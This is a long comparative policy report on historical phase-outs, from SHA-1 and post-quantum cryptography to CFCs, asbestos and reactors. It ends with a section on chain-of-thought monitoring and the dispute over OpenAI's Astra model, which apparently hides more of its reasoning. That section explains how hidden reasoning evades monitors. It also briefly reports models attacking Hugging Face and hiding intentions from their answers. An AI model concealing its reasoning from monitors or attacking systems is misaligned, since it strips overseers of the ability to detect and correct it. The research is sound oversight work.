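Browser makers were good gatekeepers partly because they earned nothing from SHA-1. Their own users would have suffered from forged certificates, and dropping the algorithm didn't make their products worse. An AI developer, by contrast, loses something valuable when it gives up a more capable architecture. Browser makers also had power over certificates because a certificate is useless unless other people's software accepts it. An AI model can work without anyone else's approval, so a gatekeeper for AI would have to control something the model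 needs, such as computing power or customers.

### The collision and the remaining uses

On 23 February 2017, researchers from Google and CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Finding them took about 9 quintillion hash calculations, over 100,000 times fewer than the birthday method needs. Despite twelve years of warning, Chrome had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates only a month earlier, and Microsoft's browsers didn't follow until May.

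SHA-1 was still used outside the web for random number generation, password storage and checking messages between two computers that share a key, according to SIDN's *NIST fully retires the SHA-1 hash function*. Many of these uses don't become insecure when someone finds a collision, which is a fair reason to give them more time.

In December 2022, NIST announced that it would phase out SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 25 years after the first attack. Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022) reports that NIST's testing programme still listed 2,272 cryptographic modules (the hardware and software that do the calculations) that supported SHA-1. After the deadline, the federal government won't be allowed to buy modules that still use it. NIST will still let people use SHA-1 to handle data they protected before then, since old signatures will still exist.

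### DES and its successor

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) took even longer to retire, partly because for many years it had no good substitute. The US government adopted DES in 1977 to encrypt sensitive data. IBM had designed it with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), and critics suspected that the NSA had weakened it. DES keys had only 56 bits, so there were about 72 quadrillion possible keys. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try them all in a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

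The stopgap was Triple DES, which is slow because it encrypts everything three times. For a permanent replacement, NIST ran an open competition. It accepted 15 designs from around the world in 1998, and the competing teams spent two years publicly trying to break each other's designs. The winner, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. It was free to use, faster than Triple DES, and far stronger. A machine that could try every DES key in one second would need about 150 trillion years to try every 128-bit AES key.

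NIST withdrew DES in 2005 and stopped approving Triple DES for new encryption after 2023. A good substitute was necessary, but the history of SHA-1 shows that having one wasn't enough. Few websites used SHA-1's replacement, SHA-2, until browsers moved to stop accepting certificates that used the older algorithm.

Openness mattered because users can't easily tell whether an algorithm contains a hidden weakness. In 2006, for example, NIST standardised a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, despite cryptographers' doubts. Leaked documents in 2013 suggested that the NSA had built in a back door, and NIST withdrew the generator. Public competitions are slower, but people won't adopt a standard they distrust.

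### A machine nobody has built

The current phase-out concerns public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret key over the internet and create digital signatures that anyone can verify. The main systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer, which calculates with quantum states instead of ordinary bits, could solve them quickly. No one has built one big enough, but Microsoft has warned that one could arrive within five years (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

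Part of the harm can start before the machine exists. Spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca summed up the problem in a simple inequality. Secrets are at risk if:

years the data must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until the quantum computer arrives

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years, needs 8 years to switch to new encryption, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption arrives in 15. A record sent just before the switch is complete should stay secret until year 28, but anyone with a copy could read it 13 years too early. Even a record sent today could be read 5 years too early, so the hospital would have had to finish switching 5 years ago.

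The quantum threat to cryptography is still a forecast, but it is well defined. Shor proved what a quantum computer could do, so the uncertainty is mostly about when somebody will build one. With hidden AI reasoning, experts also disagree about whether the harm will happen and what it would look like. The quantum case is therefore a fairly weak precedent for convincing people that AI is dangerous, but a better one for how to prepare once they agree.

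NIST asked for quantum-resistant designs in 2016 and accepted 69 the following year. In 2022 a researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later two others broke SIKE, which NIST had just advanced to another round, in about an hour on one processor core. Public testing was worth the wait, because without it either design could have become a regrettable substitute, less secure than RSA even against ordinary computers.

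The first three standards came out in August 2024. ML-KEM, the one for agreeing on keys, relies on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In March 2025 NIST chose a backup for it based on different mathematics.

Even a tested substitute can develop problems. In late 2026 Anthropic published new mathematics on the lattice problems. According to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Two days after publishing this, Cloudflare (2026) moved its own deadline for a full switch from 2029 to 2027 because AI was speeding up research.

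Many systems run an old and a new algorithm together, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST (2026) allows this hybrid approach, although it takes more computing power. Chemical companies, by contrast, could not reduce the risk of CFCs or their substitutes by using the two together.

### Deadlines and purchasing rules

NIST proposed a timetable in November 2024 and finalized it in October 2026. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) deprecates the vulnerable algorithms after 2030 and disallows them after 2035. Agencies may still use a deprecated algorithm at their own risk, but they may not use a disallowed one. The draft applied the 2030 date only to shorter keys, such as 2,048-bit RSA. The final version applies it to every approved key size, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). This makes sense because a longer key gives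 little extra protection against a quantum computer.

The White House set earlier dates for the most important federal systems in June 2026:

| Systems | Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| High-value and high-impact federal systems | Quantum-resistant key agreement | End of 2030 |
| The same systems | Quantum-resistant signatures | End of 2031 |
| Contractors covered by the planned purchasing rule | Compliance with NIST's standards | End of 2030 |
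| Federal systems in general | Complete the switch | 2035 |

Key agreement comes first because spies can already record traffic, whereas nobody can forge a signature until the quantum computer exists.

The purchasing rules have been less steady. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to ask for quantum-resistant products wherever these were widely available. President Trump removed that requirement in June 2025 and kept only the list of product types in which they were available. A year later the White House returned to purchasing with a broader plan. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gave regulators until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule for contractors. Such a rule can also change what companies sell outside government, because suppliers rarely want to maintain a separate, weaker product for other customers. Government purchasing might give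 officials similar leverage over AI developers.

Other governments have chosen similar dates. Coker reports that Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical systems, and that Google and Microsoft are aiming to finish by 2029.

### Who has switched

On the web, the first part of the switch has gone quickly. By September 2026 about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare used hybrid quantum-resistant key agreement, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026). Most of these users did nothing, since Chrome and other browsers turned it on in an update. Only about 15% of the customer servers from which Cloudflare fetches pages supported it, and each owner has to upgrade those servers separately.

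The first figure counts requests and the second counts servers, so a busy website affects the first far more than the second. If the busiest sites upgraded first, most visits could be protected all the way even with few servers upgraded. The two figures therefore don't show that 55% of visits lose their protection halfway.

Neither figure covers signatures, which are harder to replace. The replacements are much bigger, according to slides by NIST's Regenscheid (2026). A common RSA signature is 384 bytes, while the smallest version of the main replacement is 2,420 bytes. That could be a serious problem for GPS and for cars that exchange safety messages, because their radio links carry little data.

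Government systems are further behind. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) describes an October 2026 GAO audit, which found that none of 24 major agencies had fully carried out three basic preparations. The agencies had gaps in staff expertise, funding, testing plans and inventories of their own systems. Experts quoted in FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) said many agencies couldn't say with confidence which cryptography they were using. Agencies need to know which algorithms they have before they can replace them, so the June order also called for a standard list of the cryptography in each product.

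NIST expects the transition to take 10 to 20 years. If it takes 20 years from the 2024 standards, it will end in 2044, nine years after NIST's 2035 deadline.

### Swapping one part at a time

The web can change faster because its designers made the algorithm replaceable. When a browser connects, it sends a list of the algorithms it supports, and the server picks one that both can use. A new algorithm can spread gradually while old ones keep working. Railways never had this option because a train can't offer a choice of wheel spacing at each station. NIST calls the ability to replace algorithms without interrupting service "crypto agility" and notes that the transition to post-quantum cryptography has exposed how many applications lack it.

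Keeping the old option available is also risky. In the 1990s, US export rules forced software makers to include deliberately weak encryption in products for foreign customers. The US relaxed the rules around 2000, but many servers kept supporting the weak versions for compatibility. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could tamper with the negotiation between modern browsers and servers to trick them into using the weak encryption. A gradual changeover therefore still needs a date on which software stops accepting the old algorithm, even if almost nobody chooses it.

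AI developers can swap a separate monitoring program this easily, but not a model's architecture.

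## What decided the outcomes of the six phase-outs

All six phase-outs removed most of the hazardous technology from the markets they covered, but at different speeds. SHA-1 left the web in about three years, while the United States has taken more than thirty to phase out asbestos. Two common explanations for such differences, that a substitute was ready or that a disaster had frightened the public, each fit only some of the cases.

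### The cases side by side

The table covers the United States for lead, asbestos and tankers, Germany for reactors, and website certificates for cryptography. The years for each phase-out start with the first binding rule on the technology as a whole, so those for CFCs start with the 1987 treaty rather than the earlier bans on sprays.

| Case | Evidence of harm at the time | Precise target? | Producers | Substitute and who had it | Cost of switching | Point of enforcement | International leverage | Years to near-complete exit |
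|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Certain at high doses, disputed at low ones | Yes, grams per gallon | A few additive makers, about 250 refineries | Known refining methods, which large refiners adopted first | $608 million in 1986 for the 1985 cut | Refineries | Little | 15 (48 worldwide) |
| CFCs | Predicted, with an unexplained ozone hole | Yes, listed chemicals | About 20 | On sale for sprays; chemical companies had candidates for other uses | $21 billion for the US (forecast) | Production and imports | Strong, through trade limits | 9 in developed countries, 23 in developing ones |
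| Asbestos | Deaths among workers | Yes, named minerals | Many product makers, a few exporting countries | Varied by product; often sold by rivals | $450–800 million for the 1989 ban (forecast) | Sale and import of each product | Weak, because one country can veto | 35, or up to 47 for the last chlorine plants |
| Single-hull tankers | Spills measured, damage less so | Yes, gaps between hulls | Many shipyards and owners | Already on 4% of tankers; open to any shipyard | 9–17% more to build | Port entry | Strong, through American ports | 20–25 |
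| German reactors | Rare accidents abroad | Yes, named reactors | 4 companies | Coal and gas plants, growing renewables; many owners | €2.43 billion in compensation, plus disputed pollution costs | Each reactor | Not needed | 21 |
| SHA-1 | Calculated but not demonstrated | Yes, one algorithm | None, since anyone could use it | SHA-2, free since 2002 | Low for most websites, high for people with old phones | Browsers | Strong, through worldwide browsers | About 3 |

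All six targets were easy to define, so clear definitions can't explain why some phase-outs went faster than others. A clear definition may still be essential to a phase-out, but these cases provide no evidence of what happens without one.

The length of a phase-out depended a lot on how long the equipment lasted. Many SHA-1 certificates expired within three years. Tankers often sail for about 25 years, and Germany's 2002 quotas gave each reactor a total life of about 32 years.

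### Testing the preconditions

A finished substitute helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Double-hull tankers were already in service when Congress required them, which made the rule much easier to meet. But 98% of website certificates still used SHA-1 twelve years after SHA-2 became freely available. In 1987 the solvent used to clean circuit boards had no widely accepted replacement, yet electronics companies found several once the treaty gave them a reason to look.

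Who stands to profit from the substitute may matter more. DuPont could sell new refrigerants to its old customers. Large American refiners had already paid for equipment to replace lead, so they defended the limits on it in 1982. A company that mined asbestos had nothing else to sell, and exporting countries spent years keeping chrysotile off the Rotterdam Convention's list.

Industry concentration also has a mixed record. The research panel that CFC makers set up after a 1972 workshop had only 19 member companies, according to Andersen and colleagues. Because there were so few, governments could check their production figures, and the companies could share the cost of testing whether substitutes were toxic. But Germany had only four nuclear companies, and they fought the 2011 law in court and received €2.43 billion. The tanker phase-out worked despite thousands of owners because the ships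 all needed to enter ports. A regulator seems to need a small number of places to check compliance, but not necessarily a small number of producers.

Disasters prompted some of the phase-outs, but others began without one. Congress passed the double-hull rule the year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and Germany shut seven reactors within days of Fukushima. But browsers rejected SHA-1 before anyone had published a collision, and the American lead limits followed no particular disaster. An earlier disaster, the workers' deaths in 1924, had not stopped leaded petrol from spreading across the country. A disaster can also lead governments to choose the wrong remedy, as when Europe demanded double hulls sooner after two tankers broke up in heavy seas.

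The ozone hole is harder to classify. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), says it did much to change the politics, because it was vivid and people already feared skin cancer. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that most scientists at the time considered it an anomaly that didn't fit their models and might have had natural causes. Both accounts can be true, since the public can become alarmed before scientists have an explanation.

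Scientists also nearly missed the hole. According to Benedick, satellites had recorded the low ozone levels, but engineers had programmed the computers to reject readings so far below what the models predicted. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without any visible effect on ozone before the collapse began. People who wait for a warning sign may get it late, and may miss it if their instruments are designed around the danger they expect.

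Scientific agreement is the precondition people most often misremember. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* describes the science behind the treaty as solid and little contested, but Benedick recalls that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. He also recalls that the available readings of ground-level ultraviolet radiation had fallen rather than risen, and that the models' results changed each time scientists refined them.

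The CFC negotiators had a major international assessment from 1986, which concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses. Agreement about how the harm would happen was enough for a 50% cut. The full phase-out came only after scientists confirmed the cause in 1988, so stronger evidence made a difference. Asbestos is the counterexample, because scientists broadly agreed on its dangers by the 1960s, but the United States had no lasting ban until 2024.

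Trade leverage mattered a great deal in the ozone and tanker phase-outs. Germany closed its reactors without it, and France banned asbestos on its own, because much of the benefit was domestic. Leverage becomes important when the harm crosses borders or production can move abroad. For example, DuPont warned that without broad participation, other companies would shift CFC production to countries outside the agreement.

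Lead and asbestos show the effect of court standards most clearly. One federal court let the EPA restrict lead because it posed a significant risk, without requiring proof of harm. Another struck down most of the agency's asbestos ban because the EPA hadn't ruled out milder measures. But no agency had to justify the double-hull requirement, because Congress wrote it into law, and browser makers needed no legal authority for their phase-out.

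A difficult legal test doesn't always stop a ban. Sunstein notes that the EPA banned CFC sprays in 1978 under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the same law under which its asbestos ban failed. By 1978 nearly every American company had already switched to other sprays, so the industry had little left to defend.

The wording of a law can also reduce how much proof a regulator needs. In 1977 Congress let the EPA regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer, if the effect could reasonably be expected to endanger health. The agency didn't have to prove either point conclusively.

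### Rival explanations of the Montreal Protocol

Most of the scholarly argument is about ozone. Sunstein thinks the treaty succeeded mainly because it was a very good deal for the United States. The EPA estimated that it would bring the country $3,575 billion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion, and that even acting alone would have been worthwhile. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, and it helped settle a dispute within the Reagan administration between the EPA and the more sceptical budget office.

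By the same reasoning, the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, looked like a bad deal for the United States. Influential studies found that the country would pay more than it gained, and it refused to ratify the treaty. Britain moved in the opposite direction, first resisting controls on CFCs, which its chemical industry exported, and later pressing for controls on greenhouse gases.

Although acting alone was worth so much, the United States wanted a treaty because acting alone would barely reduce ozone loss by 2100. Forecasts at the time were that, without any controls, the ozone layer would shrink by 15.7% by 2050 and 50% by 2100. American action alone would reduce the loss in 2050 to 10.4%, but the loss in 2100 would still be 49% because other countries' emissions would keep growing. Under the treaty, the loss in 2100 would be 1.2%.

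The American figures counted skin cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165, so they depended heavily on how much weight the analysts gave to people not yet born. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) objected that cost-benefit analysis can't meaningfully be applied to climate change, and that a much wider range of activities causes climate change than ozone depletion. His second point is a serious problem for the comparison, because Kyoto might have failed for requiring changes to the whole energy system, regardless of the estimates.

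Sunstein's theory does only moderately well on the other phase-outs. The 1985 cut in lead passed a cost-benefit test easily. But Congress also required double hulls, whose benefits Brown and Savage later put at about a fifth of the costs, and Germany closed reactors at a cost that probably exceeded the benefit. Sunstein could reply that outcomes depend on how governments and voters see the costs, and few drivers would have noticed if double hulls added 10 cents to the price of a barrel of oil.

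Scott Barrett argues that trade limits made it costly to stay outside the treaty. This fits well with Sunstein's explanation, which uses American cost and benefit figures from Barrett's book. They differ on whether protecting the ozone layer was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by cheating although all would do better by cooperating. Sunstein says it wasn't, which seems right for the United States. But many developing countries expected much less benefit, so their decisions probably depended more on trade and on money from the Multilateral Fund.

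Benedick gives more of the credit to scientists and negotiators. The European Community opposed strong controls, and its governments worked so closely with industry that his team came across an official instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC maker. Benedick insisted that the American delegation never exaggerate the science, to avoid giving opponents an easy target. The opponents overreached when some officials in Washington suggested that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. The ridicule that followed helped lead President Reagan to support strong controls.

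The Foreign Service Journal (2010), a magazine for American diplomats, also credits American leadership, along with regular meetings to revise the treaty. Diplomats are likely to favour diplomatic explanations, but Benedick argues persuasively that the agreement could easily have failed, even with a favourable cost-benefit estimate. His account does less to explain why companies then cut CFCs faster than the treaty required.

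Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, argues in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002) that governments usually can't tell whether an industry is right when it says a change is impossible, because the people who know work for the industry. Two studies in 1979 ran into this problem. The research organisation RAND concluded the United States could cut CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences put the limit at 50%. Both had relied partly on what companies told them.

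The treaty's technology panel started work in late 1988 and did much better. It often reported that companies could cut further and faster than anyone had thought, and its estimates usually turned out to be accurate or slightly cautious. Parson argues that companies sent their best experts because they now had to meet the 50% cut and wanted help. The panel set up separate groups for refrigerants, solvents and other uses. Members of each group knew enough to check one another's claims, and their differing interests gave them a reason to do so. Until 1990 the panel excluded CFC producers, because negotiators didn't trust them.

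In this kind of assessment, experts judging whether a problem has a solution sometimes also find one, which changes the facts they were meant to report. According to its synopsis, Parson's 2003 book credits the panel with promoting the cycle of limits and innovation that Dugoua also described.

The panel sometimes failed. When companies thought they could block further controls, they didn't participate seriously, and the reports were weak. When a judgment could make or ruin a firm, its experts withheld information. Andersen and colleagues, who include a former co-chair, admit that the foam committee dismissed some market information and over-promoted fluorocarbons, the chemical family that includes HFCs.

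Parson's explanation is the most useful of the four for anyone designing a phase-out, but it depends on a binding rule already being in place. The experts he describes took part because of the 50% cut, so their participation can't explain how governments agreed to it. Sunstein and Benedick explain that agreement better, and Barrett better explains why the remaining countries joined.

### Studies of larger samples

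Wider research on phase-outs has so far described them more than it has tested explanations for their outcomes. The 870 publications that Trencher and colleagues reviewed were mostly about single cases or similar ones. Some patterns from this wider research do match the six phase-outs. Attempts to end coal power are more likely to fail where the state owns the electricity market or the country mines coal, and state-owned refineries likewise slowed the end of leaded petrol. Governments are most likely to announce an end to petrol cars when they think their own carmakers will gain from the switch to electric ones, much as DuPont hoped to gain from new refrigerants.

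A team led by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research examined 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries over 25 years. It found only 63 successes, with an average emission cut of 19%, according to Daily Times' *Combining climate measures key to slashing emissions*. Bans on coal power stations or combustion-engine cars didn't produce large cuts by themselves. The successful cases also used taxes or other price incentives, as Britain did with coal and Norway with cars, according to Energy Monitor's *Many climate policies falling short on emissions reductions*.

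Timing may explain part of this result, because a ban that takes effect years after it is adopted will do little to reduce emissions in the meantime. The result also concerns emissions rather than whether a technology disappeared.

In Swiss cantons that banned fossil-fuel heating or came close to it, 80 to 95% of replacements for fossil systems used renewable or waste heat, according to the University of Sussex's *Quasi-Bans*. The shares were much lower in cantons with softer rules. This difference seems to favour bans, but all the policies included exceptions, transition periods and subsidies, which fits the finding that bans work best alongside other measures. The cantons also chose their own rules, and those with bans may have been more willing to change anyway.

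### What six cases can't settle

Six cases are too few to separate the causes. If each of the six preconditions is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most six.

The causes also tended to occur together, which makes their separate effects hard to identify. Between 1985 and 1988, scientists reported the ozone hole, DuPont came to support regulation, economists told the White House that controls were well worth their cost, and an international panel confirmed that CFCs were depleting ozone. Trencher and colleagues found the same difficulty more widely, since there were several motives for phasing out each of the ten most studied targets.

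Famous successes are also easier to study. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Can Global Chemicals Governance Help Phaseouts in Other Sectors?* says that phase-outs of harmful substances have been surprisingly effective "once agreed", which may be true but leaves out every proposal that was never agreed. The review by Trencher and colleagues covered only English-language articles, which paid little attention to Africa and South America, and interest in nuclear phase-outs rose after accidents. According to GESDA, most experts now regard the Montreal Protocol as a fortunate case that governments have rarely managed to repeat.

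### Conditions to check

The conditions below are therefore best treated as factors that made success more likely. None of the six phase-outs clearly met all of them. The evidence is strongest for the second condition, because advice about SHA-1 from organisations that couldn't refuse a certificate achieved so little. It is weaker for the fourth, because Germany's reactors closed even though no nuclear company stood to gain.

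1. Two inspectors with the same access, working separately, would agree on whether a product falls under the rule.
2. A few hundred organisations at most control something the product needs, such as a port or a browser, and a regulator can check what they do or they have their own reasons to enforce the rule.
3. At least one candidate substitute does the same job in tests, and someone independent has estimated the extra cost and looked for new hazards.
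4. At least one major company would gain from the rule, or would lose money if the government dropped it.
5. Independent experts agree on how the harm would happen, and can name a measurement that would show the danger growing.
6. If the harm crosses borders or production can move, the countries with the rule control something that outsiders need.
7. The law states how much risk justifies action and whether the regulator must first rule out milder measures, and it allows the rule to be tightened on expert advice.

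## Readable or hidden reasoning: the dispute over OpenAI's Astra

On 1 September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built its next model, Astra, to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The report alarmed safety researchers, because developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI answered that the change was small. Its own tests then showed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the evidence so far doesn't show that the architecture was the main cause.

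### Three ways around the written step

A standard transformer can do only a limited number of sequential steps before producing a token, so long reasoning has to pass through its chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues described this as a safety opportunity that developers could easily lose in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They point out that training mostly rewards the final answer, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought may find an intention that the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

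A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs the same layers several times before producing each token, which reduces its need for text. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model with 22 layers. The top layer's output goes back into the bottom layer for a second pass, so each token gets 44 layers of calculation. No readable text appears between the passes.

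Continuous latent reasoning goes further and drops the written tokens. The model feeds the numbers from its top layer back in as if they were the next word of its reasoning. After a series of these hidden steps, it writes its answer in text. The developer decides how long the hidden chain can be.

Text diffusion models start with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revise the whole block until it makes sense, rather than writing from left to right. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma works on 256 tokens at a time. Between revisions, it passes on its current draft as readable text, along with a set of numbers that blends the most likely tokens for each position. People can't read these numbers directly.

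### Counting hidden steps

To compare such designs, researchers need to measure how much reasoning can stay hidden. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes one such measure. The paper breaks a model's calculation into simple operations that each take one or two numbers, and marks the points that people can read, such as tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through these operations between readable points.

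Only steps that must happen one after another add to the depth. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the model can add them in pairs and then add the two totals. Adding 1,024 numbers this way takes only ten steps. A model can therefore do a lot of parallel calculation and still have a low depth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

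| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply the input by a weight (1), apply a simple function (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four products (2), apply a simple function (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four products (2) | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

Suppose the output goes back in as the input for a second run. The opaque serial depth is still 9 if people can read the number between the runs, but 18 if they can't.

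Strictly, the definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing as the model. Without the size limit, a giant lookup table could replace any model in very few steps. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so the published figures are upper limits. For Google's four Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 to 11,662.

The length of the text has little effect on the limit in a standard transformer. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, doubling the length adds only 8 steps. But if that model reasoned through 1,000 unreadable thoughts, each a full pass through its layers, the limit would be around 4.5 million steps.

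| Design | What sets the hidden depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Number of layers |
| Looped transformer | Number of layers times number of loops |
| Recurrent network, which carries internal numbers from each token to the next | Number of layers plus length of the text |
| Continuous latent reasoning | Number of layers times number of hidden thoughts |
| Text diffusion | Number of layers, times the number of revisions if nobody can read the steps between them |
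| Any model with a permanent memory that people can't read | No limit |

Some theory supports the idea that depth matters. Under assumptions that most computer scientists accept, shallow circuits can't solve certain problems, including some kinds of planning, however much they do in parallel. A low-depth model should therefore have to write down part of any sufficiently complicated plan. But the theory doesn't establish how much depth a dangerous plan would need.

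### What counts as readable

DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth depends almost entirely on whether its intermediate steps count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) compares it with the corresponding Gemma 4 model, which has an opaque serial depth of up to 21,235. DiffusionGemma's figure is 608,016 (28.6 times as much) if the steps between revisions are unreadable and 23,571 (1.1 times as much) if they are readable. The higher figure assumes 48 revisions, but the model usually needs only 12 to 16, which would cut the figure to about a third.

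Engels and colleagues then tried to find out which figure was fairer. They restricted the blended numbers to tokens with a probability of at least 3%, and the model still did as well as before on coding, maths and science tests. Most of the remaining tokens were the final word for that position, a similar word or a word from a nearby position. DiffusionGemma was also about as monitorable as Gemma 4.

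The lower figure therefore seems more accurate for this model. It may not be for the next one, which might lack the design that pushes DiffusionGemma's blended numbers towards real words. Engels and colleagues warn that different designs, or much more training aimed only at right answers, could make the hidden steps far more opaque.

A regulator or company might want to know the depth before anyone trains the model, when such experiments aren't possible. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a fixed rule for this. A step counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

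- The model learned to produce it by imitating something people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The developer hasn't added new kinds of output whose meaning the model made up for itself.
- The rest of the model still treats the output as that kind of material, and not as a code for something else.

They call the result NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. In the open models they examined, it mostly followed the number of layers and had grown slowly in recent years. Designs that carry hidden reasoning through a whole text could raise it enormously. Sheffield and colleagues want AI companies to report the figure.

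The rule has errors in both directions. Further training doesn't affect NLS depth, even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish, so a model could have a low depth but unreadable reasoning. The rule also excludes blends of several tokens, so it would probably give DiffusionGemma the higher figure, although tests found it about as easy to monitor as an ordinary model. The American double-hull rule had a similar drawback. Compliance was easy to inspect, but the rule shut out other designs that might have been as safe.

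### The report and the replies

An unnamed source told The Information that Astra used recurrent depth. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Hashim (2026) quotes him in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* but describes the change itself as a very small step towards hidden reasoning.

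Kahn (2026) collected other warnings in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to find out what had happened.

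OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He said that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming more fragile, but for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had himself asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, in a 2025 paper with Korbak and colleagues.

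Pachocki's statement answered the worst fear, that Astra could reason at length without writing it out. GPT-4 could do little in a single step, and a model at most twice as deep should still have to write out long reasoning. Pachocki didn't deny that Astra used loops, and OpenAI gave few details of the design. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online analysis from the week of the report, guessed that Astra had three or four loops.

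Several critics worried less about Astra than about what would follow it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

Greenblatt worried that a company could train a model to use many loops, release it with only a few, and raise the number when competitors caught up. To make an ordinary transformer deeper, the company would have to train a new model. The number of loops, however, can be changed after training. Huginn's developers, for example, trained their research model with an average of 32 loops and then ran it with 64.

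So far, however, larger looped models have used fewer loops. Ouro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, uses four, and the largest published one, Loopie, uses two. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop improved their model but wasn't worth the extra computation. If the same is true of the biggest models, companies will have little reason to add more loops, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

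Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, questioned whether a limit on depth offers much protection. Experts on circuits had told him that it helps only if the limit is very low, and that a depth in the hundreds is too much. The researcher Fabien Roger had earlier suggested a far looser limit, counting a model as reasoning mainly in text if it does no more than 100,000 hidden operations in a row. By Roger's count, GPT-3 does about 400 per token, so it could run 250 times before reaching that limit.

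Roger's 400 operations for GPT-3 and the thousands that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for much smaller models come from different ways of counting. Pachocki's factor of two is hard to check without knowing how he counted and whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole text. In an ordinary transformer, the two depths are nearly the same. But some looped models save memory by reusing storage between loops, which lets the first loop on one token use results from the last loop on the previous token. In such a model, the hidden chain can keep growing with the text, even if each token gets only a few loops.

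### What OpenAI's own tests showed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", detailed in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the main tests, a second model, the monitor, tried to work out something about how Astra had done a task. For example, the researchers might add a hint to a question and check whether the monitor could tell that the hint had changed Astra's answer.

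The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it correctly clears. If it catches 80% and clears 90%, multiplying the two gives 0.72. OpenAI repeated the tests with three kinds of monitor:

| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Harder to monitor at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and answers only | Easier to monitor |
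| Everything | Harder to monitor at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, which were sometimes nearly empty and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, the gap mostly closed for longer ones, but Astra remained harder to monitor in two of the tests.

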